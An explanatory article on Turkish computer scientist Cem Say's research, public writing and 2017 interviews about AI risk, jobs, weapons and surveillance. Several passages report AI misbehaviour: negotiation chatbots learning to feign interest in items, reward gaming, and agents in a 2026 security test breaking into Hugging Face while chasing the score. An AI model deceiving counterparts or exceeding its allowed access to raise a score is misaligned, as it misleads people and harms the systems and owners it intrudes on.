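# Cem Say's Turkish-language lectures, interviews and writing on AI

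## Who Cem Say is and where he writes and speaks about AI

Ahmet Celal Cem Say, born in 1966, is a Turkish theoretical computer scientist and science writer. He has explained artificial intelligence (AI) to Turkish audiences since 1993, at first in occasional magazine essays and later in books, talks, television appearances and a weekly newspaper column. He publishes most of his research in English and nearly all of his work for the public in Turkish.

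Say has spent almost his whole career at Boğaziçi University, a public university in Istanbul that teaches in English. According to his home page there, he received his first degree in computer engineering in 1987 and his doctorate in 1992, with the first thesis in the department's PhD programme. He became an assistant professor in 1992, an associate professor in 1996 and a full professor in 2003. His courses have included introductory AI, natural language processing, the theory of computation and quantum algorithms.

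In 2026 he reportedly moved to Kadir Has University, a private university in the same city. There is still no official confirmation. His Boğaziçi home page predates the reported move, and he was not on Kadir Has's list of computer engineering staff in September 2026. Staff lists often lag behind appointments, so his absence is only weak evidence against the report.

### Research

Boğaziçi University lists Cem Say's research interests as theoretical computer science, quantum computing, AI and natural language understanding. He began in AI, with a doctorate in qualitative reasoning, a field in which researchers try to predict how a system will behave without using exact numbers.

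When a bath's tap is running and its plug is out, a person can tell without measuring anything that the water will rise at first, that it will drain faster as it gets deeper, and that it will either settle at some level or spill over the edge. QSIM, an algorithm that the American computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers published in 1986, reaches the same answer mechanically. It describes each quantity by its place among a few landmark values (empty, full) and by its direction of change (rising, steady, falling). From the present state it generates every next state that smooth change allows, discards those that break the known relations between the quantities, and repeats. The output is a tree of possible futures. In the bath's three futures, the water settles below the rim, settles exactly at the rim, or reaches the rim while still rising.

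Some of Say's early papers, published in 1993 and 1998, improved the step that discards impossible states. His thesis and a 1996 article with his supervisor, Selahattin Kuru, addressed the reverse problem, which engineers call system identification. The program starts from a record of how the quantities behaved and looks for relations that would produce that behaviour.

In 2003 Say and his colleague H. Levent Akın published "Sound and complete qualitative simulation is impossible". A simulator is sound if it never leaves out a future that a real system fitting the description could have. It is complete, in their sense, if it never includes a future that no such system could have. Say and Akın proved that no simulator accepting the full range of QSIM's descriptions can be both, so any sound one will, for some inputs, also predict things that cannot happen. In 2006 Say and Özgür Yılmaz showed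 that the problem remains even when the language for describing systems is cut down considerably.

From about 2009 his papers are almost entirely about the theory of computation, the study of what machines can solve in principle and how much time, memory, randomness or energy they need. Much of this work concerns finite automata, simple machines whose memory stays the same size however long the input is. Some of it is about verifiers, machines that check a proof somebody else supplies. In 2014 Say and his frequent co-author Abuzer Yakaryılmaz showed that a finite automaton allowed only a fixed number of coin tosses can check proofs for exactly the problems in NL, a standard class usually defined by machines whose memory grows slowly with the input. In the same year he and Ryan O'Donnell, an American-based theorist, studied hypothetical computers that can send information back in time, and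 found that one time-travelling bit is as useful as a logarithmic number of them. His more recent papers examine how much energy a computation must use. The latest entry in *A. Journal Papers*, the publication list on his newer home page, is a January 2026 article on quantum machines with very little memory.

Say trained in AI, taught it for decades and proved theorems about the limits of one kind of AI program, so his explanations of what computers can and cannot do in principle are close to his own research. But none of the papers he lists is about training neural networks, weapons or the labour market. He speaks about killer robots and lost jobs as a well-informed computer scientist, and his arguments on those subjects carry only as much weight as the evidence he offers for them.

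### Early programs for Turkish

Alongside the work on qualitative reasoning, Say and his students and colleagues wrote programs that worked with Turkish. In 1993 they presented one that played *Bir Kelime – Bir İşlem* ("One Word, One Operation"), a television quiz in which contestants build long words from given letters and reach a target number by arithmetic. A Turkish crossword generator followed the same year. In 1994 Say wrote "ELIZA speaks Turkish" with Çiğdem Aytekin and Erkut Akçok.

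The original ELIZA was a chatbot, a program that converses in writing. Joseph Weizenbaum built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, matched the sentence to a stored pattern, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the result into a ready-made question. If a user wrote "I am unhappy with my job", the program could reply by asking why the user was unhappy with the job, without any understanding of what a job was.

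Swapping words is harder in Turkish because the language is agglutinative, meaning that it adds endings to a stem to build up meaning. "I am not happy with my job" is *İşimden memnun değilim*. To ask "Why are you not happy with your job?" a program has to produce *Neden işinden memnun değilsin?* Here "my" and "I" are both the ending *-im* rather than separate words, but *-im* has to become *-in* in *işimden* and *-sin* in *değilim*. The vowel in such endings also changes to suit the word before it. A Turkish ELIZA therefore needs some grammar, where the English one could work with a short list of substitutions.

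These programs link Say's research to his outreach. They gave him examples that a Turkish reader with no training could recognise, such as a quiz show, a crossword or a conversation in Turkish. They also raised the question of whether a program that handles language understands it. Say put the verb in quotation marks in the title of another 1994 paper, "Türkçe 'anlayan' programlar" (Programs that "understand" Turkish). In the title of his first listed essay for a general magazine, from 1993, he teases a computer for becoming a poet. Say does not state the connection between the research and the outreach on his home pages. It is an inference from the titles and from the dates, since the technical papers and the essay appeared within about a year of each other. He returned to the subject in 2001 with a journal article on programs that understand arithmetic problems in Turkish, and in 2004 with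 a paper, written with F. Canan Pembe, on searching Turkish texts.

He also helped build a Turkish-speaking computing profession. He co-edited the proceedings of the second Turkish symposium on AI and neural networks in 1993 and of the eighth in 1999. He had written a textbook in English on the C programming language with two colleagues, and a Turkish translation by one of them, Fedon Kadifeli, came out in 1993.

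### Basic terms

Artificial intelligence, in Turkish *yapay zekâ*, means computer systems that do tasks which need intelligence when people do them. Boğaziçi University's page *Artificial Intelligence*, which names Say among the researchers in the field, gives learning, reasoning, problem-solving, perception and language understanding as examples. The definition doesn't specify a method, so it covers both ELIZA, for which people wrote every rule by hand, and systems that work out their own rules.

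Systems of the second kind use machine learning. The programmer supplies examples, or a way of scoring results, and a procedure that adjusts the program until it does better. Most current systems learn with a neural network, a mathematical structure with very many adjustable values. Nobody sets those values one by one, so even the system's builders may be unable to explain a particular answer.

In one form of machine learning, a program tries out actions and is trained to increase a numerical score called a reward. The reward is only a number, although the word suggests pleasure. The program may find a way to raise its score that its designers never intended. For example, a cleaning robot that scores points for each piece of rubbish it picks up could score well by emptying the bin and picking up the same rubbish again.

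A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. It is the technology behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Say gave his interviews on the dangers of AI in 2017 and published his first popular book in 2018, so his comments about chatbots from that time refer to earlier and much weaker programs.

Other terms concern what AI may do to people. "Killer robots" is the popular name for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision each time. Technological unemployment is job loss caused by machines taking over people's work. Citizen scoring means rating people from collected data and tying benefits or penalties to the rating. Existential risk is the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses control of its future. A weapon or a scoring system can do great harm without posing an existential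 risk, and an argument about one of these dangers does not necessarily support a claim about another.

### Essays, books, columns and broadcasts

Say gives the same essays and books for general readers as his newer list, *A. Journal Papers*. The table below shows the main ones, and includes the 2005 article on Gödel because he returns to the subject in his writing on AI. He gives no sales or circulation figures, so the last column describes the intended readers of each kind of publication.

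| Year | Work | Where it appeared | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | "Sen de mi şair oldun ey bilgisayar?" (Have you become a poet too, O computer?) | *Çağrı*, a literary magazine | Readers of poetry and literature |
| 1998 | "Akla doğru" (Towards the mind) | *Cogito*, a journal of philosophy and ideas | Educated general readers, mostly from the humanities |
| 2005 | "Gödel'in eksiklik teoremi" (Gödel's incompleteness theorem) | *Matematik Dünyası*, a popular mathematics magazine | Students, teachers and amateurs of mathematics |
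| 2012 | "Yapay zeka, doğal zeka ve özgürlük" (Artificial intelligence, natural intelligence and freedom) | *Bilim ve Ütopya*, a magazine of science, culture and politics | General readers with political interests |
| 2012 | Two chapters, one of them on AI and Gödel's theorem | *Bilgisayar ve Beyin* (Computer and Brain), a volume from a series of meetings | Academics and interested lay people |
| 2018 | *50 Soruda Yapay Zekâ* (Artificial Intelligence in 50 Questions) | Bilim ve Gelecek Kitaplığı, a popular-science imprint | Beginners |
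| 2020 | *Yeni Dünya, Yeni Ağ* (New World, New Web) | Destek Yayınları, a general publisher | The general book-buying public |
| 2021 | *En Hakiki Mürşit* (The Truest Guide) | Doğan Kitap, a general publisher | The general book-buying public |
| 2023 | *Yapay Zekâya Giriş* (Introduction to Artificial Intelligence), with Sedat Yalçın and Bahadır Yıldız | Hisar Eğitim Vakfı Yayınları, the imprint of an educational foundation | High-school students |

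Gödel's theorem, which appears twice in the table, states that any consistent, mechanically checkable set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. It comes up in debates about AI because some philosophers have used it to argue that human minds can do things no computer can.

Say has written about AI for the public since the 1990s, but rarely at first. His lists contain only a handful of such pieces from the more than two decades before the 2017 interviews, all in publications for people who already read about literature, ideas or science. The true number may be higher, because neither list itemises his journalism or broadcasts. Four books followed between 2018 and 2023, and the move towards larger audiences is clear from the kinds of publisher alone.

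Say writes regularly for two publications. *Herkese Bilim Teknoloji* ("Science and Technology for Everyone") is a popular-science magazine for readers already interested in science. *Oksijen*, a weekly newspaper launched in 2021, runs his science column every week alongside politics, business and culture, so the column can also reach people who would never buy a science magazine.

He has also given several talks on AI and robots at TEDx events in Turkey. Local organisers run these events under licence from TED, and the recordings are normally free online. As a science commentator he has appeared many times on national television, which has the largest potential audience of the outlets listed here. Say gives no dated list of these appearances and suggests that visitors search for his name on YouTube. Recordings found that way may have been uploaded again years later, so each one must be dated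 before it can be used as evidence of what he thought at a given time.

*Bilim ve Gelecek* ("Science and Future") is a popular-science magazine that also owns the imprint that published his 2018 book. No article by Say in the magazine has been found. Neither his CV nor his newer list, *A. Journal Papers*, includes one, although both include essays as short as his one-page piece in *Çağrı*, so he probably didn't write a substantial essay for the magazine. He may still have written a brief piece or given an interview, since both lists also omit his individual pieces for *Oksijen* and *Herkese Bilim Teknoloji*. His 2012 essay appeared in *Bilim ve Ütopya*, a separate magazine with a similar name.

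## The 2017 interviews on killer robots, job losses and Facebook's chatbots

In the summer of 2017, news sites in several countries reported that Facebook had shut down an AI system because its chatbots had invented their own language. Mike Wehner (2017), in *Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI*, called the episode a lesson in how an artificial mind might turn against its creators. Say responded to the story in Boğaziçi University's *Future nightmare of humanity is not evil robots, it's unemployment*, an interview with him and two department colleagues, Levent Akın and Ethem Alpaydın. The interview is undated but probably took place in August 2017, since the interviewer treats the Facebook story as recent news. Elif Sarmış translated it into English, so nuances in the wording may be hers.

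The same three professors also appear in Boğaziçi University's *It is Time for a Robotics Law*, along with Burçak Ünsal, who teaches cyber law at the university. That interview is also undated, but the interviewer mentions the US presidential election of "last November", which places it between the end of 2016 and the autumn of 2017. In the interview, Say comments on killer robots and gives his fullest answer about jobs.

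### The bargaining experiment

In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) set out to build programs that could bargain with people in English. In their game, two players must divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) that both can see. Each has a private list of what the items are worth. The whole collection is worth ten points to each player, but their values always overlap enough that they can't both score ten. The players exchange messages, and then each separately records the agreed division. If the records differ or the players give up, both score zero.

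One game in the paper, between a program and a person, had these values:

| Item | Number | Points each for the program | Points each for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The program began by asking for everything except the ball. The person refused, saying the ball was worth nothing to them, although it was worth two points. The program then asked for only the hats and offered the rest, and the person accepted. The program scored ten points and the person six. The books were worth nothing to the program, but because it had first asked for them, giving them up looked like a concession. Lewis and colleagues found many cases of this feigned interest, which nobody had programmed.

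The programs learned in two stages. In the first, a program learned to imitate people from 5,808 games that paid volunteers had played online. It wrote fluent English but conceded too easily. In the second, it practised against another program, and its reward was the number of points it won.

After each practice game, the training procedure compared the score with a running average. If the score was above average, the procedure made the words the program had used more likely in future, and if it was below, it made them less likely. Words near the end of the conversation counted for more. For example, if the average is 5 and the program scores 8, the last word gets a credit of 3, and a word ten places earlier gets 3 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 1.8.

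This calculation doesn't measure the quality of the English, so a polite sentence and a string of repeated words earn the same credit if they lead to the same deal. When the researchers let both programs keep adjusting, the two could drift away from ordinary English together as each got used to the other's odd phrasing. In an exchange that the fact-checking site Snopes reproduced, one program wrote that balls "have zero to me" and then kept repeating "to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared such codes to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

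The published method has two safeguards against the drift. The researchers adjusted only one of the two programs and left the other as it was after the imitation stage. The frozen program can't learn a new code, so a message that strays too far from human English is less likely to win a good deal. After every four reward updates, the researchers also gave the program they were adjusting one update to imitate the human conversations.

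The reward-trained program was still somewhat worse than the imitation program at predicting what people actually wrote. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a program predicts text, was 5.86, compared with 5.47 for the imitation program. Lewis and colleagues point out that the gap may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

Their strongest program also planned ahead. Before each turn it generated ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best average result. It beat the imitation program by 8.3 points to 4.2. Against people it came out only slightly ahead, by 4.6 to 4.2, and it reached a deal in 57% of games, compared with 77% for the plain imitation program. Many people left with nothing rather than give in to a partner that kept rephrasing the same demand. The practice partner had rarely walked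 away, so good results against it overstated how well the program would do with people.

### How well the professors described it

According to Say, Facebook had not pulled the plug on its chatbots. He said the researchers had forgotten to include a rule about speaking English, so the program drifted away from English grammar. When they noticed, they stopped it and retrained it, this time rewarding proper English as well.

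Say was right on the main point. Mike Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic, that the project was continuing, and that the team had stopped only the experiments in which the programs misused English. The dates support Say too. The paper and Facebook's own announcement, which describes both the drift and the remedy, came out in June 2017, weeks before the press stories about an emergency shutdown.

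Say's explanation of the mechanism is less precise. The programs had no set of rules from which someone could have left out English. They had learned it by imitation, and the reward that followed didn't depend on their using it. The paper doesn't describe a reward for good English either, only the frozen partner and the extra imitation. But Lewis told Snopes that the team had used established techniques "to reward them for using English correctly", so Say was repeating the researchers' simplification.

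Akın called the news story fabricated and explained it much as Say did, but said more about the project's purpose. Alpaydın thought the media had exaggerated and said that, as far as he knew, the researchers had shut the programs down because of errors. This is roughly true of the early experiments but could make readers think the project had failed. Of the three, Say explained most clearly what had stopped and what had continued.

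Turkish readers had other sources for the correction. On 3 August Deniz Yuret, a researcher at Koç University in Istanbul, posted *FaceBook'un yapay zeka programı dünyayı ele geçirmeyi düşünmüyor* (2017) ("Facebook's AI program is not thinking of taking over the world") on his blog, with links to the original paper and to sensible coverage in English. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017), published in India four days later, criticised the press for not explaining that such invented languages were not new.

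Say added that there had never been any danger, which is plainly correct for a game about hats and balls. But neither he nor his colleagues mentioned the chatbots' feigned interest, which is a more important finding for safety than the garbled English. In a post quoted by Business Standard, Batra made the general point that programs trained on a task "will often find unintuitive ways to maximise reward". How much harm this can do depends on what the program can access.

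### Existential risk in the "near future"

Say went straight from the Facebook story to the existential risk from AI. Considering AI's possible economic effects, such as unemployment, he believed this risk was "negligibly small in the near future".

His colleagues also dismissed the danger and gave more reasons. Akın argued that Elon Musk, who had just called AI an existential risk, probably meant systems equal to a human being, and that nobody could build those with existing techniques. He said each program had only one purpose, so a chess program could not diagnose patients. Alpaydın saw no reason to fear that robots would destroy humanity. He suspected that Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who disagreed with Musk, were each speaking for their own companies.

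Say concluded only that at least one of the two men must be badly wrong about AI's potential. That follows if they were talking about the same thing, but Akın doubted that they were. If he was right, both men could have been correct.

In the same month Say gave a twelve-minute interview to SBS Turkish, the Turkish service of an Australian public broadcaster. Ozuner (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence with Prof. Cem Say*, summarises him as saying that machines can be more intelligent than humans. This is consistent with what he told Boğaziçi University if he expected such machines to be a long way off. But it means his reassurance depended on timing, and he did not estimate when they might arrive.

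In September 2017 he discussed the Facebook bots again, along with AlphaGo and Tay, on *Açık Bilinç*, a programme on the Istanbul station Açık Radyo. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before, and Lewis and colleagues built on its combination of imitation, reward and simulated play. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users, within a day in 2016 because it was posting racist messages. Akın had told Boğaziçi University that AI becomes dangerous only when people use it with evil intentions. Tay fits that description fairly well, since some users set out to corrupt it, but the Facebook bots' drift doesn't, because nobody involved meant any harm.

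It is unclear how long a period Say meant by the "near future". Five years would have ended in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, while twenty would run until 2037. Humanity's survival so far is weak support for the forecast, because a 1% risk of catastrophe over those years would still have left a 99% chance of seeing none.

The comparison with unemployment doesn't show that the risk is negligible either. Even if job losses are far more likely than extinction, extinction may still deserve attention because so much is at stake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. To support his forecast, Say would have to argue that the probability is so low that the expected deaths are still few, or that people could deal with the danger later.

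Later events have weakened Akın's reasoning more than Say's forecast. A single large language model can now play chess, answer medical questions and write software. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. As in the Facebook experiment, programs had pursued a score in a way nobody intended, but this time they entered another company's computers. The break-in threatened nobody's survival, so it doesn't refute Say's prediction, but it does show why the harmlessness of the 2017 chatbots was poor evidence about more capable systems.

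### Unemployment

All three professors considered job losses a more serious worry than evil robots. Say argued in the robotics-law interview that people can assign a robot any task they can define or specify. Robots that can also learn, he said, could do work that seems to need creativity, such as making a film or writing a column in a particular newspaper columnist's style.

Taken literally, the first claim is too strong. Deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop is a precisely defined task, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do it in every case. Say teaches the theory of computation and knows this, so he presumably meant the kinds of tasks people do for a living.

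His prediction about creative work has held up better than the expert opinion of the time, as large language models can now imitate a columnist in seconds. Akın cited a report in which the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, put creative and managerial jobs among the least likely to be automated. The institute estimated that existing technology could automate 53% of activities in retail and 43% in finance.

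Say also argued that a robot capable of doing a job will take it over completely only if it offers a significant advantage, so conditions in the world economy will determine which jobs stay with people, and in which countries. For example, a machine that costs $30,000 a year makes financial sense as a replacement for a worker who earns $60,000, but not for one who earns $15,000. On this view, workers in a lower-wage country like Turkey might keep some jobs for longer, though they could still lose them if foreign competitors automate and undercut their employers.

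Akın was the most hopeful. He said that automation had historically destroyed jobs and then created new ones, such as pilot and programmer, which did not exist in the nineteenth century. He added that other researchers expected this wave to end differently, in a global economic crisis or in a utopia where nobody has to work. He considered widespread unemployment the worst case but thought proper planning could prevent it. Alpaydın feared unemployment on an unprecedented scale, followed by famine and mass migration, with AI as only one of the causes. He expected all cars to drive themselves within 15 or 20 years and people to need a new profession about every 20 years, so he wanted the state to retrain drivers. His guess that Turkey had a few thousand professional drivers was far too low, since Istanbul alone has more than 17,000 licensed taxis.

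Alpaydın was also the only one to ask what Turkey should do. Japan has a low birth rate, so robots that replace workers make sense there, but Turkey already had high unemployment, and he wanted it to use AI to make workers more productive. He suggested that Turkey could develop software that translates speech in real time for people who don't know a foreign language, rather than build robot tourist guides.

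This question is useful for any project, although the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Translation software helps a shopkeeper serve tourists, but an interpreter may lose a day's work because of it. A policy of assisting workers would also have to deal with the international competition Say describes.

The evidence from 2025 doesn't show mass unemployment, but AI may already be reducing employment for some groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used US payroll records to find a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours in Denmark. Say gave no date or size for the job losses he expected, so neither study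 settles whether he was right. His ranking of the two dangers was reasonable, but the disaster Alpaydın described had not happened by 2025.

### Liability, regulators and killer robots

Say was asked who would be responsible when a robot hurts somebody. He said it would be much like an elevator accident, where nobody blames the elevator but the manufacturer, the maintenance firm or the building's owner may be at fault. Akın likewise expected courts to decide case by case between the company and the user. Alpaydın put the responsibility more firmly on the manufacturer, as with a faulty autopilot.

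The elevator comparison works well for asking whether the machine itself is to blame, but it is less helpful for proving which person is. An investigator can find a worn cable, but a neural network that makes a fatal mistake may have no broken part. Say conceded that an AI system might one day work as a judge or a police officer, but he thought society was not ready, at least in the short term, to let one rule on its own guilt.

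The interviewer also asked about the hacking of self-driving cars. Say suggested making the cars more intelligent so that nobody could hack them, and said a new official body might strictly regulate the software of crucial systems. The second idea is better, since a more intelligent program can still have security holes. Alpaydın considered hacking an ordinary computer security problem, and Akın wanted built-in devices that would stop a hacked machine from doing anything dangerous.

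Say was less confident about rules for robots in general. He thought agreeing on basic principles would be very difficult, though an international team of lawyers, philosophers and engineers could draw up a list and develop it into international law. Even then, people could break the rules. He also said that a robot caring for the elderly may record everything in a home and send the recordings to a data centre, which raises privacy problems that a human carer doesn't. He described the world as being at the "we need to talk" stage and had heard of no work on the subject in Turkey.

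The interviewer asked about the campaign by Human Rights Watch, which in 2012 had called on countries to ban fully autonomous weapons. Say replied that "such bans serve the purposes of only those who issue the ban" and that he did not think anyone would implement one. Alpaydın agreed that a ban would fail, because people who want to wage war will use whatever they have. Akın said that limits on such weapons would not harm civilian research.

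Say's conclusion needs more support than he gave it. A ban can serve the interests of the states that propose it and still work, if enough other states also gain from it. In 1995 governments agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely. Some governments have broken the ban on chemical weapons, but most have destroyed their stocks. A stronger argument for his pessimism, which he didn't make in the interview, is that inspectors can count missiles or chemical shells, while an army could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one by changing its software.

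He also left out governments using AI against their own citizens. He took that up a year later in his first popular book. In a passage from it that the Turkish chamber of computer engineers quotes (BMO, 2019), he says that people using AI to oppress other people is a more realistic risk than an AI uprising.

### "There is no use fearing the inevitable!"

Say ended his interview with Boğaziçi University with this remark. He came closest to arguing for it earlier, when the interviewer suggested that people would have rejected the Industrial Revolution if they had foreseen the environmental damage. Say disagreed, saying it had also brought innumerable advantages.

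This is an argument that the Industrial Revolution was beneficial. It doesn't show that nobody could have stopped or delayed it, let alone that its worst effects were unavoidable. Factory and clean-air laws changed how industrialisation turned out without ending it. To show that it was inevitable, Say would need another premise, such as that countries and companies compete too hard for any of them to hold back. His doubts about weapons bans suggest that he believed something like this, but he didn't say so explicitly.

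The analogy is also weak on existential risk. People survived the Industrial Revolution and can weigh its gains against its harms, but Musk was warning about a catastrophe that could destroy humanity and leave no one to make that judgment.

A milder reading fits the rest of the interview better. Say may have meant that AI was coming however people felt about it, and that panic was a waste of energy. He could then propose a regulator for critical software as a sensible precaution without contradicting himself. But that would also mean some of AI's dangers are avoidable, and a moderate fear of those could be useful if it led governments to set up the regulator in time.

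## The book 50 Soruda Yapay Zekâ and the public lectures

Say's first popular book, *50 Soruda Yapay Zekâ* ("Artificial Intelligence in 50 Questions"), came out in 2018, a year after the interviews. It consists of fifty questions with Say's answers, so a reader can go straight to a topic. The drawback is that other writers can easily quote an answer without the reasoning behind it, as they have with both answers discussed below.

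Much of the book is a history of the attempt to build a thinking machine. Say discusses the British mathematician Alan Turing on page 28. *Felsefe Perspektifinden Yapay Zekâ, İnsan, Sanal Gerçeklik ve Gelecek* (Acar, 2019), a philosophical article in a Turkish tax journal, cites that page for Turing's reputation as the father of computer science and the founder of AI. In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine when given a description of it. In 1950 he asked whether machines can think and proposed a game to settle the question. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't, Turing saw no good reason to deny that the machine thinks.

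Other histories begin with the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, whose organisers named the field. Starting with Turing instead introduces the idea of a thinking machine before the research programme, which suits a book by a theorist.

The book doesn't require any knowledge of computing. In a short 2023 blog review, *Artificial Intelligence in 50 Questions*, Şen tells newcomers not to worry, because Say starts with the basics and adds examples and scientists' life stories. The book also gave her a stronger sense of why philosophy, logic and mathematics are worth studying, so readers probably need some patience with abstract argument.

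### Can a robot fall in love?

On page 159 Say answers this question with *olabilirler*, which means "they can" or "they may", since the Turkish ending covers both ability and possibility. He is talking about what robots could do in principle, so the answer doesn't imply that any robot in 2018 was in love.

Whether he was right depends on what love is. If it means behaving as a lover does, by seeking one person's company and putting that person's interests first, engineers could build a robot that does so. It is much harder to say whether the robot would feel anything. One argument that it could is that if the brain is a physical system, a computer could in principle reproduce its workings, and if love consists in those workings, the computer would love. Critics reject the last step, pointing out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anybody wet. Supporters reply that a simulated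 addition really is an addition. The two sides disagree about whether simulating a feeling, like simulating addition, produces the real thing.

Acar cites Say's answer in an endnote to a passage on whether machines could be conscious, fall in love, feel fear and show courage. She relies there mainly on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought a conscious robot possible and described large biological molecules as natural robots. As she reads him, inner experiences such as pain and fear don't really exist, so a robot without them would lack nothing that humans have. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that such experiences don't exist. Say's one-word answer is compatible with Dennett's view but doesn't commit Say to it.

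### Question 44

In his answer to question 44, Say says some people worry that AI will one day rise up and crush humanity. He thinks a more realistic risk is that people will use AI as "an unprecedented tool" to crush other people, by methods he has just discussed. He concludes that defending democracy and opposing exploitation will still be a duty in the technological future.

The oppressors in Say's passage can be employers and companies as well as governments, because "exploitation" (*sömürü*) covers them too. The passage therefore applies to a warehouse that times its workers' every movement as well as to a police state.

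In *Adil ve Demokratik Gelecek İçin Nasıl Bir Yapay Zekâ?*, the opening speech at one of Say's talks, Ulusaler (2019) raised profiling, surveillance, persuasive algorithms and citizen scoring before quoting the passage. Ulusaler, not Say, chose and worded these examples, but they show how such oppression could work.

Profiling means inferring facts about people from the traces they leave. A program starts with people whose politics, say, are already known, looks for patterns in their purchases, movements and contacts, and then searches for the same patterns in everyone else. Suppose a government wants to find 6,000 protest organisers among 60 million adults, and its program correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 5,400 organisers and about 600,000 innocent people. An honest court would throw out such evidence, but a government that mainly wants people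 to be afraid of protesting may not mind the errors, so the program's inaccuracy does little to protect people.

Surveillance best supports the word "unprecedented". In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, and many more informers, to watch some 16 million people. Somebody had to listen to the tapes and read the letters. Software can now transcribe every call and pick out the ones that mention a strike. A government that uses it needs far fewer helpers who could refuse orders or talk to journalists.

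Ulusaler referred to Richard Thaler, who won the 2017 Nobel prize in economics, when discussing persuasion. Thaler's best-known idea is the nudge, a way of presenting a choice that steers people without forbidding anything, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Ulusaler extended this to algorithms with data on a very large number of users. Such a program can try many versions of a message and send each person the one that worked best on similar people. People persuaded this way may believe they made up their own minds. The program learns quickly how to get clicks because it gets the results within seconds. A secret ballot doesn't provide this feedback, so success in advertising doesn't prove that the same methods can swing an election.

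Ulusaler gave China as his example of citizen scoring and described people there as being watched everywhere. This was an exaggeration in 2019, when China had no single score for every citizen. Courts blacklisted people who had not obeyed judgments, usually orders to pay a debt, and barred them from flights and fast trains. Some cities ran their own points schemes, often using ordinary record-keeping rather than AI. But scoring is dangerous even without AI, because people start to censor themselves once a penalty in one part of life shuts them out of others and nobody is sure which actions count.

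### Is oppression the more realistic risk?

Say had good grounds for his ranking in 2018, because governments were already using computers to watch and censor their citizens, while a machine uprising was hypothetical. Like his 2017 comparison with unemployment, the ranking doesn't show that the less likely danger is small. But this time Say only compares the two dangers and doesn't call the less likely one negligible.

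An uprising is also the easiest version of the danger to dismiss. People could lose control of an AI system without a rebellion if its designers gave it a badly chosen goal and enough access to pursue it. Say's comparison doesn't cover this possibility.

The two risks are also linked. A ruler who replaces police officers with software removes people who might refuse an order, but who might also notice a malfunction and stop it. Some loss of control may suit an oppressive government. If a program cancels a critic's benefits and no official can explain why, nobody has to answer for the decision. The ruler benefits from this only as long as the errors harm other people.

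Defending democracy helps against both dangers, because journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose a faulty system as well as an abusive one. But it isn't enough against the second danger, because a freely elected government can also put a program in charge of something important and then be unable to correct it.

### The talk of 26 January 2019

Say spoke about these questions at an event held by the Chamber of Computer Engineers (BMO) and the magazine *Bilim ve Gelecek*. Its title was the question of what kind of AI a just and democratic future needs. The event was part of Justice and Democracy Week, held every year from 24 to 31 January in memory of murdered journalists and intellectuals, including Uğur Mumcu and Hrant Dink. Ali Can Ulusaler, who opened the meeting for the organisers, said that journalists in Turkey, including his own father, were still being tried and jailed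 for their work.

Ulusaler listed the questions he hoped the meeting would answer. Political decisions in a democracy get their legitimacy from representation and voting, so he asked whether AI would strengthen or weaken democracy once it became part of the decision process. He asked whether a machine could have a conscience, given that people have to live with the decisions they make. He also asked whether the public could inspect the code, and whether AI would concentrate power further. He said automated censorship, the monitoring of communications and state-backed fake news were already helping authoritarian governments, and asked whether people or machines would learn to resist them faster.

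Ulusaler then read out Say's passage from question 44 and urged the audience to do their duty, adding his own call to put their fears aside. Say had ranked one fear above another, and people who take oppression seriously have reason to keep some of that fear.

Say spoke next and was due to sign copies of his book afterwards. The published speech ends before his talk, so it is evidence only of the organisers' concerns and the passage they chose from his book. The questions are Ulusaler's, and Say may not have answered them all.

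The engineers' organisations were still raising such questions seven years later. On 1 April 2026 TMMOB (2026), the federation of Turkish engineers' and architects' chambers to which BMO belongs, published its opinion on a report by parliament's AI commission. It criticised the commission for focusing on growth, competitiveness and administrative efficiency while neglecting public oversight, privacy and labour. The commission had welcomed automated decisions in public services, but TMMOB warned that they could reduce officials' discretion and make it harder for citizens to object. It insisted that a human must always make the final decision.

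That rule helps guard against machine errors, but it does little against the danger in question 44, where the oppressors are human and already make the final decision. TMMOB's demands for transparency and independent audits are more relevant. It wants the authority to do the audits itself, which would give its members more power as well as protect the public.

BMO had its own list of these concerns when it invited Say in 2019, and they are common in AI policy debates, so the similarity to question 44 is not evidence that he influenced the opinion.

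### Other lectures

Say also gave the first of Boğaziçi University's "Open Lectures". The university announced it in an undated notice that linked to a news story about AI that writes poems and plays football. A robot footballer has to find the ball with a camera, stay on its feet and act before the other players move, but goals provide a clear score for it to learn from. A program that writes poems avoids those difficulties but has no agreed score for a good poem. Say's interest in computer poetry went back to his 1993 essay in *Çağrı*.

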